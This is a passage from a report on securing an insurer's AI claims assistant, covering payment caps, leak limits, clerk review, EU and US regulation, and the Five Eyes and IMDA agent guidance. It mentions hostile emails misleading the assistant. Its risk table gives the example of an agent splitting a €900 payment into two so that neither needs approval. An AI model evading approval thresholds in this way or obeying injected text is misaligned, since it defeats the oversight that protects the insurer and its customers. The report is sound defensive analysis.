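Software outside the model enforces every limit. Anything above a cap goes to a clerk, so the insurer should first use last year's payments to check how often an honest garage would exceed €2,000.

The dishonest garage that could have collected €449,100 in 90 days through false invoices for €499 could now collect at most

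€2,000 × 3 = €6,000

through small payments. A fault that affected many garages at once could still misdirect €20,000 a day. That money would go to businesses the insurer knows, and it could probably recover much of it. The insurer would also have to inspect a sample of the cars to catch larger invoices for repairs that never took place.

The worst leak the assistant could cause on its own has shrunk from 3,000 medical documents to the non-medical documents on one claim, sent to somebody involved in that claim. Such leaks could happen repeatedly, and an accident report sent to the wrong driver can still do harm. A hostile email could also pass on a false claim number or type of request, which might mislead a clerk.

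The clerks remain the weakest part. If 20 emails a day contained medical documents, the clerks would have 120 requests to check and eight minutes for each, up from 2.4. But the automatic payments mostly remove easy cases. If all four of the wrong requests assumed earlier still reached the clerks, and they still caught 70%, 1.2 a day would get through, the same as before. If they caught 90%, 0.4 would. The insurer can find out whether the extra time has raised the catch rate only by running another round of planted requests.

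The head of claims could accept these risks for twelve months and record in writing the figures behind the decision. The acceptance would lapse earlier if any of the listed changes occurred without a reassessment, or if the measured catch rate fell below 70%. Once it lapsed, the assistant would only prepare payments and emails, and a clerk would have to send them.

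## What laws and official guidance require

The head of claims can accept a business risk on the insurer's behalf, but not a breach of the law. If the insurer is in the European Union, two laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an assistant handles personal data. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties that depend mainly on what an AI system is used for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of those duties in July.

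Governments also publish voluntary guidance. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies published guidance on AI agents, and Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework. Both documents give more detail than the laws do about what an assistant's logs should contain.

| | Status | Data access | Human control | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding | Only the personal data that the purpose requires | Limits on fully automated decisions with serious effects | Proof of compliance and a record of every breach, but no list of log fields |
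| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Rules on training data and the relevance of input data | People must be able to override and stop the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Voluntary | No broad or unrestricted access | Approval before high-impact actions | Tools used and information retrieved |
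| IMDA | Voluntary | The minimum for the task, and generally no more than the user has | Approval at chosen checkpoints, with audits of the approvers | Logs that nobody can delete, with priority for high-risk actions |

### When the GDPR requires an impact assessment

The GDPR limits the use of personal data to what a purpose requires, so how much data an assistant can access is a legal question as well as a security one. The original claims assistant could open 200,000 documents to answer a question about one repair invoice, which the insurer would struggle to justify.

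An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The law names three cases in particular:

- automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them
- large-scale use of health data or other especially sensitive data
- large-scale monitoring of public places

The law gives no number for "large scale", so 3,000 medical documents might or might not qualify. European data protection authorities have published nine warning signs and consider an assessment necessary in most cases with two of them. The claims assistant has at least two, because it uses health data and applies new technology. The insurer should therefore do the assessment.

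The answers to the three questions about data, actions and records would supply much of the assessment's content. The insurer would also have to explain why an AI assistant needs to read medical reports at all. If the risk remained high despite the safeguards, the insurer would have to consult the data protection authority before going live. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, so giving the assistant a broader credential or a new tool could trigger a legal duty to do so, as well as an internal check.

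The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Refusing a claim can harm the customer, though paying one rarely does. The original assistant could edit a claim's status, which might amount to refusing the claim, but the redesigned assistant cannot change the status.

Adding a clerk's signature does not necessarily solve this problem. The authorities' guidelines require the clerk to have real influence over the decision and the authority to change it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an assistant's recommendations if clerks approve them without reading them.

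### Reporting a breach with incomplete logs

An organisation has to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report describes what happened, the likely consequences, the response and, where possible, the approximate number of people and records affected.

Suppose the attacker who contacts the insurer on day 45 includes a page from a real medical report. The insurer then knows that data has leaked and has until day 48 to report it. The GDPR lets an organisation send an incomplete report first and add details later. But the original assistant's logs would already be gone, so the insurer may never be able to complete the report.

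If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also inform them without undue delay. A leaked diagnosis would usually qualify. Records of retrieved documents and tool arguments could let the insurer write only to the one customer affected. Otherwise, it might have to alert everyone who appears in the 3,000 medical documents, most of whom would worry for no reason. If contacting everyone individually took disproportionate effort, the insurer could issue a public notice instead.

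The GDPR requires organisations to protect data and demonstrate compliance, which is a reason to keep good records. It also forbids them to keep personal data longer than necessary, though it does not set a retention period for an assistant's logs. Keeping document identifiers longer than full text is a sensible way to meet both requirements.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that are likely to pose a high risk. An insurer should check the current text when it writes its incident plan.

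### Which assistants the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act has two lists that determine whether a system is high-risk. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

The claims assistant does not set prices, so it probably falls outside both lists. If the insurer used the assistant's summaries of medical reports to price health insurance, the assistant would probably become high-risk without gaining access to any new documents. A recruitment assistant that can only read and rank CVs would normally be high-risk too, even though it cannot send emails or spend money.

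The legal label is therefore a poor substitute for a security rating. An assessor using TrustX would put the claims assistant in the top tier, even though the AI Act may not classify it as high-risk.

There is also an exception for Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow preparatory task. It does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exception must still document its reasoning and register the system. The amendments simplified the registration form.

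The main duties for high-risk systems now apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The duties apply to systems already in service on these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could discourage organisations from redesigning old assistants, even when a redesign would make them safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

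Some duties already apply whether or not an assistant is high-risk. The insurer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the amended rule does not require it to guarantee any particular level. Since August 2026, providers have had to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The claims assistant should therefore identify itself as AI in emails to customers.

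### Logs and human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that built its own software around a purchased model would probably be both. If the claims assistant were high-risk, its original design would raise problems under all four of the following articles, which the July amendments left unchanged.

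| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Problem with the original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | It records only prompts and tool names |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it | Emails and small payments go out before anyone can review them |
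| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | It deletes logs after 30 days |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, and keep logs for at least six months | Two clerks have 2.4 minutes per request, and the logs last 30 days |

The redesigned assistant keeps logs for 180 days, which is one to four days short of the six-month minimum. Keeping them for 190 days would meet it. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires, and other laws can change the minimum period.

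Article 12 is less precise about what logs must contain. It does not mention tool arguments or retrieved passages, and it lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems. A provider could argue that a log of tool names complies, even though investigators could not use it to identify who received a payment. Technical standards may settle such questions, but their delay is one reason the duties start later.

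Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the organisation's control, so they can exclude records that a supplier holds. Another article requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Even if its assistant is not high-risk, the insurer should ask for similar terms, including access to tool arguments and notice of any change to logging.

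### What financial supervisors expect

In April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, explaining in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's traditional fraud-detection model but not an AI assistant that makes payments.

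Banks still have to control such assistants. Under the same footnote, they are expected to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise concludes that supervisors' general expectations still apply to agentic AI. It adds that the agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

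The exclusion also matters less because the guidance is not binding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, has since addressed agents directly. OCC (2026) is a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as payments and customer service. Its sixteen components include human control, documentation and auditability, and it provides an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

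State supervisors have moved in the same direction. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so examiners could put these questions to many small banks that the April guidance mostly does not address.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that supervisors have paid more attention to AI since then, citing six people familiar with regulators' efforts to contain its risks. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Banks Are Embracing AI*, reports that US and European regulators are also examining whether banks could recover from serious disruptions. For an assistant that can change records, this means testing backups and manual procedures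 as well as the off-switch.

European insurers follow EU rules instead of the US guidance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to most of them since January 2025. An insurer must send a first report on a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The classification depends partly on how many clients the incident affects and what data it involves, so an insurer with poor logs may have trouble deciding whether it has to report.

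In August 2025, the European insurance supervisor EIOPA issued an opinion on insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk. The claims assistant probably belongs in this group. EIOPA expects data governance, record-keeping and human oversight in proportion to the risk. A supervisor could reasonably ask for all three because the assistant's work involves medical documents and payments.

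### US work on standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing more detailed guidance, which private companies generally do not have to follow. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its widely used catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and teams of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it announced a standards initiative for them.

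Also in February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. The centre invited comments on how organisations should identify an agent, limit its authority and link its actions to a responsible person. The paper sets no standard, so the insurer could not yet certify its assistant against it. The assistant already has its own account, so the insurer could prepare by recording which clerk made each request.

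### The Five Eyes guidance

Standards were still immature in May 2026, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies. The partners are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and one agency from each of three other countries. The six agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five groups, and the claims assistant has risks in all five.

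| Risk group | What can go wrong | The original claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or an attacker takes over its identity | It can open ten times as many documents as a typical clerk |
| Design and configuration | Developers make unsafe choices, such as checking a permission once and reusing the answer | A search index could return files after a clerk has lost access to them |
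| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | It could split a €900 payment into two that need no approval |
| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | A wrong status change could trigger a payment in another system |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | The logs do not show who received a payment |

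The groups overlap. For example, the procurement agent had both excessive privileges and misleading logs. The groups work better as a checklist than as a way to count risks.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out even the redesigned claims assistant, because it handles medical documents for injury claims and pays garages. The assistant could perhaps still answer general questions about policy terms. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions before agentic AI, including dropping a low-value process.

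Much of the guidance would be unnecessary if everyone followed this strict advice. The agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, and they acknowledge that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. They conclude by recommending starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. The strict advice is therefore more useful as a starting point for new deployments than as a permanent ban, although the agencies do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive".

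For accountability, the agencies want developers to build in comprehensive logging by default, combine the logs of agents that work together, and make agents show where the main parts of an answer came from. They recognise that such logs can become huge, repetitive and hard to search. They recommend storage-efficient logging but do not specify what an organisation may leave out of the logs.

Their advice on operating agents is more precise. Organisations should log which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved, and any changes to its identity and privileges. Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and must not leave that decision to the agent. A person should approve any request to delete logs. The original claims assistant would fall short on logging retrieved information, even though its logs might satisfy a loose reading of Article 12.

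### Singapore's framework and actual use

The survey of deployed agents showed that companies already use them for sensitive work. IMDA accepts such uses if an organisation limits the risks and decides that it can tolerate the remaining risk. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every task impractical at scale. It revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA's risk factors include an assistant's range of actions and its autonomy. The severity of a failure also depends on the field of work, access to sensitive data and outside systems, and whether actions are reversible. Its likelihood also depends on the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to outside systems, and reliance on outside suppliers. Outside systems affect both severity and likelihood because hostile text can enter and data can leak through them. The framework does not turn the factors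 into a score, so two insurers could reach different decisions about the same assistant.

The framework is stricter about individual actions. IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and outgoing messages. But it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the €500 threshold is compatible with the framework. The original assistant's document access fits less well, because an agent should generally not have more access than the person who authorises it.

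IMDA recommends regular audits of the approvers, a sensible measure because people approved many wrong actions in the experiments on oversight. An organisation can also require a written reason for each decision on a high-risk action. A clerk with 2.4 minutes per request would probably paste in the same sentence every time, but a clerk with eight minutes could write a short reason, such as "matches estimate, account unchanged", that shows an auditor what they checked.

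One of the framework's case studies is Dayos, a company that automates business software. Its agent handles about 60% of IT tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. Engineers must approve the agent's proposed fixes for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10%. A reviewer checks a sample of the fully automated actions every two weeks. Dayos considers these actions reversible, but if the agent gave somebody access to the wrong files, that person could read them before the next review.

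Bank of Singapore uses agents on more sensitive material. They read customers' tax and property documents and draft reports on where the customers' wealth came from. People make the final decision, which limits what the agents can do, but the documents do not qualify as "non-sensitive".

Terminal 3, a data privacy company, goes further by keeping sensitive data away from the model. Its payroll agent works with reference numbers, while protected hardware holds the salaries and bank details. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the employee records, the expense limits and a maximum total transfer. The hardware blocks and logs anything outside those limits. The claims assistant could likewise request a payment to "registered garage 214" without seeing or choosing an account number.

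These case studies describe what companies do but give no comparable incident rates, so they don't show how often the companies' agents fail. Companies also have little reason to volunteer their worst results for a government publication.

The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA recommend gradual deployment. The insurer could start the redesigned assistant on repair invoices only, with no access to medical documents and with a clerk sending every email. It could add small payments once the caps and logs have passed their tests. Injury claims should come last, after the insurer has completed its data protection impact assessment for them and used planted requests to measure how many wrong emails the clerks catch.
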